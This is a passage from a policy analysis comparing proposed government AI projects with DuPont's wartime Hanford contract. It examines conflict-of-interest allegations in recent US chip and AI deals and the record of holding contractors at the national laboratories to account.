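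| Stargate | Private investors | Private companies | Private companies | Government only through permits | Investors and lenders |
| Pentagon AI agreements | Government, for what it uses | AI developers | The developer trains the model; the Pentagon uses it | Each side, by refusing the other's terms | Mostly the developer |
| Intel stake | Government and private shareholders | Intel | Intel | Intel's board, with very few government rights | All shareholders |
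| EU gigafactory | Consortium first, then public purchases | Consortium | Consortium | A public body, on ownership and foreign users | Mostly the consortium |
| Allied AI project, as proposed | Governments and companies | The joint project | Private contractors | Mainly the US government | Governments and companies, in shares still to be settled |

At Hanford, the government had almost every right that it lacks in the current American deals, and in exchange it took on all the costs and risk. The administration would now like private investors to bear the costs and risks, so it can't expect them to give up control as well.

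Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone differently under a wartime contract like DuPont's. DuPont's responsibility ended when it delivered the plutonium, and it offered no opinion on how the military would use the plutonium. A contractor that trained a government-owned model would have no usage policy to enforce. The government would also keep the model if the contractor left, whereas the Pentagon had to remove Claude from its systems.

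Because the government owned the plant, the patents and the plutonium, it kept them when DuPont left. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement and promised to stay only until October 31, 1946. Groves called its departure "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint," and the secretary of war asked Carpenter to reconsider. Carpenter politely refused, and General Electric took over.

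When DuPont came back in 1950 to build new reactors at Savannah River, it again set conditions: full responsibility for the facilities and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required them. The fee was another dollar. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the government had only just paid the first one because terminating the Hanford contract had taken so long.

### Where the comparison breaks down

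The government was the only possible customer for plutonium, so DuPont gave up very little by letting it own the plant and the patents. The company earned its money from chemicals, explosives and nylon, and it kept its plutonium staff in a separate division.

AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. They own their models, earn most of their revenue from commercial customers and use the same engineers for both kinds of work. If OpenAI gave the government all rights to its best model, it would be giving away its main product. A one-dollar fee would be unacceptable. Even a 2 percent fee on a $250 billion cluster would bring in only $5 billion, a small sum to investors who value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

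The wartime government also had no private plutonium industry to take over. It bought the land, paid for new plants and hired companies to build and run them. If a government started an AI project now, private companies would already own the data centers and chips and employ the staff. The government could build its own cluster, but it would still have to hire people away from those companies or persuade the companies to lend them.

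Finally, DuPont was helping to win a war. Carpenter accepted a job he didn't want because Groves convinced him that the country needed it. Some AI executives might respond to a similar appeal, but competition with China is not a declared war, and the companies' shareholders would expect a profit.

Advocates have a reasonable reply to the commercial objection, which is that the state doesn't need to own everything the companies make. Under Belfield's plan, the project would own the newest and most dangerous models, while licensed companies adapted them and sold services to the public. Private developers could also buy previous-generation chips. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to privately run power stations. Many companies already combine military and commercial work. General Electric, for example, has long made engines for both fighter jets and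 airliners.

The licensing plan would preserve some commercial revenue, but probably not enough to satisfy the leading companies. Customers pay the most for the newest models, and a company limited to older chips would lose that business to the project. The companies might still agree if the alternative were worse. If Congress decided that some models were too dangerous to sell commercially, their developers would lose that market anyway, and the government would become the only possible customer, much as it was for plutonium.

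General Electric could replace DuPont because the reactors were running and the government owned the designs. To be equally safe from a contractor's departure, an AI project would need to own the model weights, the training code and the records of how the model was made, as well as the data center. It would also need to keep enough of the engineers who understood them.

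## The case for keeping government out of the deals: favoritism and conflicts of interest

DuPont ran Hanford for a fee of one dollar, but companies expect to make money from today's AI deals. In some cases, officials who influence the deals, or their relatives, own shares in the companies. Critics on the right and left both see a problem but disagree about the remedy.

Free-market critics want the government to stop making such deals. DeHaven, the Cato Institute analyst, thinks a shareholder can't regulate neutrally, and told CBS News that the government has become a referee with "a personal stake in the teams." Even if the government never favors the companies it partly owns, their rivals will find that hard to believe.

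Lincicome, also at Cato, objects to the coercion behind recent deals. Companies could usually turn down older federal subsidies if they disliked the terms, but he argues that the recent deals followed threats to block a merger (US Steel), stir up opposition to management (Intel) or ban exports (Nvidia). Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) adds that taking a stake can lead to more spending, because the government may have to invest again if the company struggles.

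Critics on the left accept public ownership in principle, and Sanders wants far more of it, but they object to private negotiations that reward access to the president. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five Democratic senators asked whether officials were serving the country or "the personal interests of the President and his close associates."

### How discretion becomes something to trade

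A company that meets fixed, published criteria for a permit gets it whether or not the company knows anyone in government. When an official decides case by case, the company has a reason to find out what the official wants, and the official can ask for something in return, perhaps without breaking any law.

*Equity as Tribute* (Gans 2026) models what happens when a government takes shares in a company it regulates. Suppose a chip company is worth $100 billion under current export rules, and officials threaten a restriction that would reduce its value to $70 billion. They offer to drop the threat in exchange for a free 10 percent stake. The owners accept because their remaining 90 percent would be worth $90 billion, which is more than the $70 billion they would have under the restriction. But they are $10 billion worse off than before the threat, so their consent doesn't show that they benefited.

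Gans concludes that a government able to create such threats will make them just large enough to push the price of its stake down to the legal minimum. He doesn't favor a ban, because in his model governments normally give shareholders' interests too little weight, and a stake without control can correct this. He recommends a cap on the stake's size and a minimum price equal to what the shares would have been worth without the deal. In the example, the government would have to pay $10 billion for its 10 percent, so it would gain nothing from the threat.

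The Intel deal roughly followed this sequence. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump suggested that the government take a 10 percent stake, and Tan agreed. Based on Intel's closing share price of $24.80 before the deal, the government got a discount of about $1.9 billion on the whole stake. This doesn't prove that Trump planned the sequence, and Intel might have offered a discount to any large investor.

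Companies may also seek favor without being threatened. SoftBank invested $2 billion in Intel days after news of the government's plans leaked, and Lincicome suggests SoftBank wanted to please Washington. SoftBank may instead have thought that government backing made Intel a safer investment, but rivals without that backing would still be at a disadvantage.

Lincicome also points to the defense contractor L3Harris, which won two contracts from the administration and Lockheed Martin three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business. L3Harris called the contracts its largest to date. The Pentagon may have both invested and ordered because it wanted more rocket motors, but a competitor that lost the work would have trouble telling this from favoritism.

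### The Abu Dhabi campus

The most serious allegations concern the United Arab Emirates. On May 15, 2025, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and several American companies would help operate it. Only American cloud companies and approved providers could use its computing power, and the two governments would cooperate on screening customers.

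The campus's first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, an overseas branch of OpenAI's program. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Khazna, the developer, said in August 2026 that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and would deliver capacity to customers by the end of the year. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that work continued during a regional conflict in which drones hit two Amazon data centers in the country. This is Khazna's own account of its progress, and an enclosed building may not have any working chips.

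G42 also needed permission to buy American chips. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says G42 must meet security and reporting requirements. The five senators value the chips at more than $1 billion and say American security officials had worried that China could gain access to them.

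### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that an investment vehicle he backed had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement on January 16, 2025, four days before his father's inauguration.

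Trump, his sons and the sons of his envoy Steve Witkoff founded World Liberty. Senator Murphy's office alleges in *Murphy on Trump's Secret Deal with the UAE* that at least $187 million went to the Trump family and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor that also backed Stargate in the United States, did business with World Liberty too. On May 1, 2025, two weeks before the presidents unveiled the campus, Reuters reported that MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Reuters attributed this to World Liberty co-founder Zach Witkoff, according to the headline cited by the Senate Banking Committee.

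A stablecoin is a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. The issuer typically receives a dollar for each token and earns interest on it until someone cashes the token in. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. World Liberty could therefore profit from MGX's investment in Binance.

The senators write that the Emirati investment "appears to be paying off." Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* counts at least 10 policy actions since the investment that benefited the UAE. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that a World Liberty spokesman said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff took part in the 49 percent deal and called claims linking it to chip policy "100% false." The White House also denies any conflict of interest.

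The administration might well have approved the UAE's chips without the investment in World Liberty. The UAE's ambassador credits the approval to long talks between the two governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes it as part of a wider strategy of "Compute Diplomacy" in the Gulf. Humain, a Saudi company, got permission to buy the same number of chips on the same day, though the senators' letter doesn't allege that any Saudi investor bought part of World Liberty.

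The Saudi comparison doesn't rule out that the money affected the timing or terms of the Emirati approval. The senators present no direct evidence of a trade and ask for hearings partly to find out whether one took place. Either way, the secrecy was harmful because the public learned of the reported stake about two months after the chip approval, so Congress couldn't question the conflict before the decision was made.

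### A possible stake in Nvidia

On November 23, 2026, the day Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a government stake in the company but worried about an insider-trading lawsuit. He added that it was "probably not too late," according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Semafor then reported that he had raised the idea. He had discussed it with administration officials but hadn't approached Nvidia, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus*.

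Nvidia was worth about $3.7 trillion, so a 10 percent stake would be worth $370 billion, roughly 12 times the total of the federal equity deals counted by late October. Intel exchanged federal grants for shares, but Nvidia has no comparable grants, so the government would need to spend new money or offer something else, such as easier export licenses. The second option is very close to the situation Gans describes.

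Trump also has a personal interest. His disclosures put his Nvidia stock at $13 million to $58 million at the end of 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock*. A Washington Post analysis put it at $6 million to $71 million on September 23, 2026.

The ranges are wide because the forms list each trade only as a range of values. The lower estimate assumes the smallest possible purchases and the largest possible sales, and the upper estimate assumes the reverse.

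Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent on the day Huang returned. Trump said he had personally "convinced" the board to rehire Huang. CBS News estimates that Trump gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million that day, before the price slipped. A gain of $14.8 million would be an enormous conflict of interest for an ordinary official, though it is only about a quarter of 1 percent of Trump's wealth, which Forbes puts at more than $6 billion.

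The White House says that outside financial institutions manage the portfolio, that it mirrors stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence the trades. If this is true, Trump didn't choose to buy Nvidia, but he can still know that he owns it and which decisions would raise its price. Zeballos-Roig's *Trump cites his own Nvidia stock* reports that Trump doesn't use a blind trust, which would keep him from knowing what he owned.

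Some of the suspicious trades look less suspicious in context. IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock* reports that Trump's accounts bought at least $500,000 of Nvidia stock on January 6, 2026, a week before the Commerce Department formally allowed sales of the company's H200 chips to China. But Trump had announced the policy in December, so a buyer in January didn't need inside information. According to Roytburg, accounts in Trump's name also began buying Intel stock in March 2026, months after the government took its stake. Nobody has alleged insider trading in that case.

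Trump may even have pushed for a policy that would have cost him money. A former official told the Washington Post that Trump had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick three times to restrict exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Lutnick resisted because he feared a trade war with China, according to Antena 3's *Trump ar fi deținut acțiuni Nvidia*, a Romanian report on the Post's analysis. Ethics experts cited in the report say no evidence has emerged that anyone broke conflict-of-interest law.

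### Companies with ties to officials' families

Several other companies connect officials' families to the government or to the AI buildout. The table draws on Lincicome, the Washington Examiner's *List* of government interventions, and *New York Times investigation*, a summary of the Times's reporting by the Albanian outlet Albeu.

| Company | Connection to an official or relative | Connection to government or AI |
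|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker | Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm, 1789 Capital, backs it | $620 million Pentagon loan and $50 million from the Commerce Department, in exchange for warrants and shares |
| USA Rare Earth, a mining company | Ties to Cantor Fitzgerald, which Lutnick once ran and his sons now control | The federal government owns part of it |
| Crusoe, a data center builder | 1789 Capital backs it | Builds Stargate's Abilene site |
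| Hut 8, a data center company | Owns most of American Bitcoin, where Eric Trump is chief strategist | Nvidia will reportedly lease much of its planned Texas site |

Vulcan is the clearest case because it received federal money directly. 1789 Capital says Trump Jr. shares in the firm's profits but isn't on the committee that chooses its investments. Like the White House's reply about Nvidia, this statement covers who picked the investment but not who benefits from the government's decision.

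The Pentagon also backed other rare-earth companies, so it may have chosen Vulcan on its merits. To judge that, investigators would need to know which companies asked for money and how officials ranked them. Crusoe is a much weaker example, because construction at Abilene began in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

### Which rules bind officials

The main federal conflict-of-interest law, a criminal statute, bars executive-branch employees from taking part in a specific government matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. An official who owns a lot of Nvidia stock must therefore normally sell it or stay out of decisions about the company.

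The law doesn't apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress, as Richard Painter, a former chief White House ethics lawyer, told CBS News. As a result, a president who owns Nvidia shares can legally order the Commerce Department to approve the company's export license, while a department official who owns far fewer shares may commit a crime by deciding on it.

The statute binds Lutnick but doesn't cover the finances of his adult sons, who control Cantor Fitzgerald. Under separate ethics rules, officials should consider stepping aside when a close relative's involvement would make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality, but an agency can still let them take part.

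A waiver lets an official work on a matter despite a financial conflict. The person who appointed the official must first decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. Suppose a White House adviser has $500 million, including $5 million in a chipmaker. The White House might decide that 1 percent of the adviser's wealth is too little to matter. The adviser could then keep the shares, work on chip policy and profit if the policy helped the company.

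A waiver therefore makes the conflict legal without removing it. The public can at least request a copy and challenge the reasoning, but the person who grants the waiver usually wants the adviser to start work.

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause forbids federal officeholders to accept payments or gifts from foreign states without Congress's consent. On October 22, 2026, a shareholder of Circle, a rival stablecoin company, sued Trump and World Liberty under the clause on Circle's behalf. Circle says it had no part in the lawsuit.

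The suit challenges the 49 percent investment and the Binance transaction. Trump's companies and family members received nearly $800 million from World Liberty in 2025, including more than $250 million from selling interests in the business. World Liberty could argue that these were ordinary business transactions, not gifts from a foreign state. The courts never settled that question during Trump's first term, because the Supreme Court ended the main cases as moot after he left office.

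### Who can investigate

Inspectors general can examine their agencies' records and subpoena documents from outside companies. But the president can remove them, and the White House has no inspector general, so none directly oversees a presidential adviser.

Congress can demand documents and sworn testimony, but the majority party generally controls subpoenas. When the five senators asked for hearings in June 2026, Republicans ran both chambers and could refuse, as The Block's *Senate Democrats urge Republicans to hold hearings on Trump family crypto ties* explains. Democrats take over in January 2027. Some have already requested records on the government's stakes in MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes in particular.

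The administration can resist investigators by claiming executive privilege, and a court fight over that can easily outlast a two-year Congress. Private companies can't claim this privilege for themselves, so investigators may learn more from World Liberty, Vulcan and Nvidia than from the White House.

### Evidence beyond the individual cases

Reporters look for suspicious deals, so their stories can't show how common favoritism is. A 2024 study cited by Lincicome is better evidence. It found that politically connected companies were more likely to win grants under the 2009 stimulus law but created fewer jobs than unconnected ones.

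If connected companies won more grants simply because they were larger or better qualified, they should have done at least as well as other companies at creating jobs, one of the law's main aims. Still, a grant program passed by Congress differs from share purchases negotiated with the president. The share purchases involve more discretion, but reporters can examine a few dozen deals more closely than thousands of grants.

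Cato has also tried to estimate how much political support inflated Intel's share price, but its $268 billion figure is a poor measure of that. The figure is how much more Intel was worth by August 2026 than if its shares had only kept pace with the chip industry over the previous year. Lincicome accepts that some of the difference reflects Tan's turnaround plan. Intel's value also jumped by tens of billions of dollars in one day when Trump announced a deal for it to make Apple's chips, but investors would welcome a customer like Apple at any chipmaker.

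A stronger test would take similar companies that sought federal stakes, some politically connected and some not, and compare them over several years. Researchers would need the names of the companies officials turned down as well as those they backed. The oldest of the current stakes dates only from July 2025, so it will be some time before anyone can run this test.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders argue that national need justifies these deals and that slow procedures would waste the opportunity. Analysts at CSIS say the government's stakes in companies could help secure supplies of important metals and chips, but warn that the deals could look like cronyism. Trump defended his intervention at Nvidia by saying "we have to protect our geniuses" and that the company helps keep the United States ahead of China.

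Speed is a real benefit, and it explains why officials might skip a competition or a long review, but not why they need to own shares in the companies or why a foreign official's investment in the president's family business had to be secret.

Defenders can also point out that older programs involved favoritism. The stimulus study supports them, since Congress had authorized the grants it examined. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, was one of the most prominent lobbyists for the CHIPS Act, and Intel became its largest beneficiary. Gelsinger later became executive chairman of xLight, a startup that received $150 million under the same law.

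An act of Congress clearly doesn't prevent favoritism, although it does require a public vote and can set conditions that outsiders can check.

Selling every federal stake wouldn't prevent favoritism either. The government owned no part of Nvidia when Trump pressed its board to take Huang back, and G42 needed an export license from the government, not an investment. As long as advanced chips have military uses, officials will decide who can buy them. Free-market critics are right that officials would have fewer favors to sell if they made fewer discretionary decisions, but these critics still need a way to keep officials honest in the decisions that remain.

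### Safeguards each side might accept

Publishing the terms of each deal is probably the easiest safeguard to agree on. Lincicome complains that no rules govern what an administration can buy, what it must disclose, when it can sell or how it reports to Congress. Critics on the left want much of the same information. Requiring the government to publish every agreement, with only real trade secrets removed, would also cover deals with private companies such as Vulcan, which file nothing with securities regulators.

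Open bidding would also appeal to critics on both sides, and the administration's permitting order already calls for it when developers lease land on military bases. It works for federal land, loans and contracts, where several companies can compete, but it wouldn't have worked for the Intel stake because no other US-based company makes advanced chips. For deals with a single company, Gans's minimum price would at least stop officials from profiting from their own threats.

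Independent boards would divide the critics. Sanders' bill would create one, but free-market critics fear that such arrangements would make the government's stakes permanent. *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* (DeHaven, 2026) opposes a defense bill that would authorize Pentagon stakes, even though the bill would limit them, and calls the existing practice a "power grab." A president who likes to negotiate deals himself would also have reason to oppose an independent board.

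Painter wants Congress to end the president's exemption from the conflict-of-interest law, and lawmakers from both parties have called for banning elected officials from trading stocks. A trading ban alone would let a president keep Nvidia shares he already owned, so Congress would also have to require him to sell them or put them in a blind trust.

Neither change would have revealed the Emirati investment, because World Liberty is a private family business. To reveal such investments, Congress could require new presidents to disclose foreign stakes in their families' companies when they take office. The public would then have known about Sheikh Tahnoon's reported stake before the administration approved chips for his company. Trump could veto such a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override the veto.

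## Can government hold a contractor to account? The record of the national laboratories

Officials who award a contract honestly must still make the contractor do the work safely and at a reasonable cost. The United States has tried to do this at its national laboratories since the Manhattan Project. Supporters of a contractor-run AI project point out that the laboratories have kept the country's nuclear weapons in working order without a test explosion since 1992. Sceptics point to security failures, a radioactive leak and late construction projects at the same laboratories.

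The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists 24 management-and-operating contracts as of July. They cover 16 research laboratories and eight other sites, including weapons plants, a nuclear waste repository and the national oil reserve.

### How the contract works

At these government-owned sites, the contractor hires the staff and decides how to do the work the department assigns. The FAR bars the contractor from certain functions, such as setting basic government policy or supervising federal employees. A laboratory can therefore advise on whether a warhead works, but the government decides how many to keep.

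The contractor is often a company created for that one contract. Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, belongs to the University of California, Texas A&M University and the nonprofit research organization Battelle. When a new company wins the contract, most employees stay and work for it, so competition mainly replaces the senior managers.

A laboratory contractor draws money directly from a federal account as it spends, while most companies that work for the government send a bill and wait to be paid. The department doesn't review the laboratory contractor's costs before it pays them. Officials can reject a cost afterward and try to recover the money, generally within six years.

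The contractor earns a fee on top of its costs. At the weapons sites, the customer is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the department. NNSA sets goals before each fiscal year in a document such as the *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024). Afterward, it grades the contractor, and the grades determine how much of the "award fee" it pays. Some contracts also include a fixed fee.

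The FAR directs officials conducting the required five-year reviews to consider whether qualified bidders are likely to compete and how a change of contractor might disrupt the work. Stanford University has run one laboratory, SLAC, since 1962, and the department lists no year in which anyone competed for it. At Los Alamos, the NNSA exercised all five one-year options in Triad's contract at once, though it could have renewed one year at a time. It was the third such extension for a weapons site that year, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*. This gave the laboratory stability, but the agency gave up four later chances to threaten not to renew.

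Incumbents also have a strong reason to avoid competition. In 2015 Lockheed Martin and its subsidiary that ran Sandia National Laboratories paid about $4.8 million to settle allegations that they had used federal contract money to lobby for a no-bid extension of their contract.

Finally, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government covers the contractor's liability to the public for a nuclear accident, even one the contractor caused through negligence. DuPont had demanded similar protection at Hanford. Since 1988 the department has been able to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, but universities and other nonprofits were exempt from paying until Congress changed the law for new contracts in 2005.

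### One year's fee at Los Alamos

Los Alamos had a budget of $5.28 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026). NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the money at risk under each goal and the percentage of it that Triad earned. The last column is the product of the two.

| Goal | Award fee available | Share earned | Approximate fee earned |
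|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | 90% | $8.96 million |
| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | 93% | $2.65 million |
| Science and technology | $2.85 million | 98% | $2.79 million |
| Operations, including safety and security | $4.27 million | 85% | $3.63 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27 million | 75% | $3.20 million |
| Leadership | $4.27 million | 93% | $3.97 million |
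| Total | $28.46 million | 89% | $25.20 million |

Triad lost about $3.3 million, or six cents for every $100 in the laboratory's budget. Its overall grade was "Very Good."

The evaluators praised much in Triad's performance. It delivered its first plutonium pit (the core of a warhead) for the stockpile almost three months early and met its pit production goals for the year. But they reported that many high-priority construction projects were late and over budget, that workers had suffered electrical shocks, and that staff at the plutonium facility repeatedly broke operating procedures. Triad carried out only five of the ten experiments planned at an important weapons-testing facility. It was also slow to tell the NNSA's local overseers about drone incursions and about releases it had to report to the state.

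The construction problems cost Triad about $1.1 million. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, an NNSA memo (Robbins, 2024), shows that Triad's fixed fee alone was $25.1 million that year. Triad also earned $25.4 million of a possible $27.8 million award fee. The fixed fee, nearly half of the total on offer, did not depend on Triad's grades. Triad's overall rating then fell from "Excellent" to "Very Good," but its award fee barely changed.

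Grades elsewhere were much the same. Seven of the eight weapons-site contractors earned between 89 and 92 percent of their award fees in fiscal 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, which gives no percentage for the eighth. It seems more likely that evaluators give about 90 percent for anything short of a disaster than that all seven performed equally well. The eighth contractor, at the Savannah River Site, also got a "Very Good" but earned only about $13 million of the $32 million available for meeting clearly defined milestones. An official who has to record a missed deadline has less room to be generous than one who writes a general assessment. The drawback of milestones is that a contractor may neglect work they don't cover.

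Outsiders can make these comparisons partly because an advocacy group went to court. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2026) says the NNSA began restricting access to the evaluations in 2019 and posted them online only after the group sued in 2022.

### Contractors that audited their own costs

Because the department pays first, audits are its main protection against improper charges. The department's inspector general used to do these audits but fell behind. The Government Accountability Office's *Energy Management* (1991) found that staff shortages had left gaps in the audits of the largest contractors. In 1994 the department adopted a system in which contractors' own employees audited their costs and the inspector general made limited checks of that work.

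A later inspector general criticized the arrangement in *The Transition to Independent Audits of Management and Operating Contractors' Annual Statements* (2021). At three laboratories, the contractors' chief auditors had held their jobs for 9 to 30 years. They received bonuses of $35,000 to $57,000 tied to the contractor's award fee, so an auditor who found serious overcharging could reduce his own pay.

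At the Idaho laboratory, the chief auditor had helped approve accounting methods that his department later audited. Federal auditors questioned $26 million of the same year's costs. At Savannah River, the chief auditor let managers approve purchases three years after the fact, and his department then left the problem out of its report. He also encouraged managers to withhold information that might have led the government to ask for money back. In 2020, more than a decade after the inspector general exposed the audit failures, the company paid $4 million to settle claims over improper labor charges, including executive pay above the legal limit.

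The inspector general's office was hardly neutral, since it had agreed to self-auditing in 1994 and was now asking for money to replace it. But the Government Accountability Office had warned about the conflict of interest before the system began. The department's Naval Reactors program, which develops power plants for submarines and aircraft carriers, had avoided that conflict by continuing to use federal auditors.

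Progress on independent auditing has been slow. GAO's *Department of Energy*, published in July 2025, reports that by December 2024 outside firms and other federal agencies had completed 14 independent audits covering 11 contracts, while the inspector general's own new audit division had completed none. The inspector general first estimated that independent auditing would cost $18.7 million a year, a figure that later rose to $43.7 million. The original plan forecast that the audits would recover up to $48.75 million a year. If recoveries reach that level, they will only slightly exceed the cost of the audits, though the audits may also deter overcharging that nobody would have caught. Even the higher cost is about 0.1 percent of the $36.7 billion the department committed to these contracts in fiscal 2023.

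Since 1990, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has kept the department's contracting on its High-Risk List, which covers federal programs especially vulnerable to waste and fraud. There has been some improvement, and Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements* reports that in 2019 the GAO narrowed its concern about NNSA and nuclear cleanup contracts to those worth at least $750 million. But the GAO recommendations for 2026 still place both programs on the list. Nuclear Watch New Mexico cites the GAO's finding that, over three years, combined delays on the NNSA's construction projects grew from 9 years to 30. Some of these projects are the first of their kind and would be hard for anyone to manage, but that doesn't explain why the contractors went so long without independent audits.

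### How the University of California lost sole control of Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006. Its position weakened in 1999, when prosecutors accused a scientist of copying secret weapons data onto tapes. Most of the case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges. But the case embarrassed the laboratory by showing how easily an employee could move secret files to unprotected computers. The next year, two hard drives of weapons data disappeared and turned up behind a copying machine.

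A more ordinary scandal finally ended the university's monopoly. In 2002 the laboratory fired two of its own investigators after they looked into employees' improper purchases. The director resigned in January 2003. That April, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that the university would have to compete to keep the contract.

The laboratory's next crisis came in 2004, when a new director stopped nearly all work because two secret computer disks seemed to be missing. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had mistakenly created inventory labels for them. The shutdown lasted months in some areas and cost well over $100 million, which the government paid because it reimburses the laboratory's costs.

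In December 2005 the department gave the contract to Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of the University of California, the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms. The maximum annual fee rose from under $10 million to $79 million. In October 2006, four months after the consortium took over, police answering a call about drugs found secret laboratory documents in the home of a subcontractor's former employee. The energy secretary then forced out the head of the NNSA, but the consortium kept its contract.

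### The break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on it and hit the wall with hammers. Guards inside heard the noise and assumed it came from maintenance workers.

The inspector general found that guards had stopped taking alarms seriously because false ones were so common. The inspector general also found that a security camera covering the area had been broken for months. Federal officials at the site knew about the repair backlog. They told investigators that, under the NNSA's new approach to oversight, they were supposed to watch the contractor's security system without intervening.

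The guard company lost its contract, and the NNSA cut the plant operator's fee by about $12 million. Consolidated Nuclear Security took over the plant in 2014. The change of operator was a milder penalty than it looks, because the department had planned the competition for the contract before the break-in, and Bechtel was a partner in both the old operator and the new one.

The activists revealed more about the state of the plant's security than any evaluator had. The NNSA had been paying the operator for its performance while the cameras were broken. The activists went to prison, and in 2015 an appeals court overturned their most serious conviction, for sabotage.

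### The drum that closed the waste repository

On February 14, 2014, a drum of radioactive waste burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in salt deposits deep under southeastern New Mexico. An air monitor detected the release and triggered a switch to filtered ventilation, but a little radioactive material escaped, and about 20 workers received small doses.

The drum came from Los Alamos, where staff had mixed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter to absorb liquid. Nitrates can react with organic material such as wheat and produce heat, so the staff should have used a mineral absorbent. They had followed the laboratory's written procedure, but a change had made it wrong, and nobody who reviewed the procedure had stopped that change.

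The repository stayed closed for nearly three years, and waste accumulated at other sites. The Energy Department later agreed to fund about $74 million in road, water and other projects to settle New Mexico's claims.

This time the NNSA imposed a severe penalty. It paid the Los Alamos consortium only about $6 million of a possible $63 million for fiscal 2014 and took away a year of contract extension. After another disappointing evaluation, the agency put the contract out to bid. Triad took over in 2018, with the University of California again a partner. In 2022 the department also chose a new operator for the repository. The company it chose was owned by Bechtel, and Bechtel had belonged to the consortium that packed the drum.

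Battelle, Bechtel, Fluor, Honeywell and the University of California hold all or part of 17 of the 24 contracts. Barring an organization forever because of one accident would be a mistake, especially when few others can do the work. But a contractor that doesn't expect to be barred has less reason to fear losing a site.

### Whether larger fees and private companies helped

When the department put Los Alamos out to bid, it hoped that companies with industrial experience and the chance to earn a large fee would improve management. The record from 2006 to 2018 gives little sign that they did. Besides the waste drum incident, the consortium had to halt much of the work in the plutonium facility in 2013 because its safeguards against accidental nuclear chain reactions were weak. In its latest evaluation, the NNSA credits Triad with restoring a plutonium-recycling process that the laboratory lost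 in 2013.

The larger fee let the government impose a larger penalty, because it could not have withheld $57 million from a contractor that earned less than $10 million a year. However, the penalty came after the accident, and the chance of losing that much money had not led anyone to catch the error in the waste procedure.

The companies don't deserve all the blame, because they inherited old buildings and most of the university's staff. Companies have also managed Sandia since 1949. AT&T ran it without a profit until 1993, and Lockheed Martin and then Honeywell have run it for a fee since. In fiscal 2025 Livermore, where the University of California works with three companies, earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million in fees, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us*. That is 91 percent, compared with 89 percent at Los Alamos,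 whose operator has no for-profit owners. The NNSA's grades cluster so closely that a difference of two percentage points is almost no evidence about the value of profit.

### The case for less oversight

Even after the break-in and the burst drum, two expert reviews concluded that officials should focus on what the laboratories achieved rather than how they did the work. In 2014 a congressional panel led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, called the government's relationship with its weapons laboratories dysfunctional, saying that officials checked compliance with detailed rules instead of asking whether the laboratories were achieving their mission. In 2015 a national commission on the department's laboratories similarly urged officials to decide what work they wanted and let the laboratories decide how to do it.

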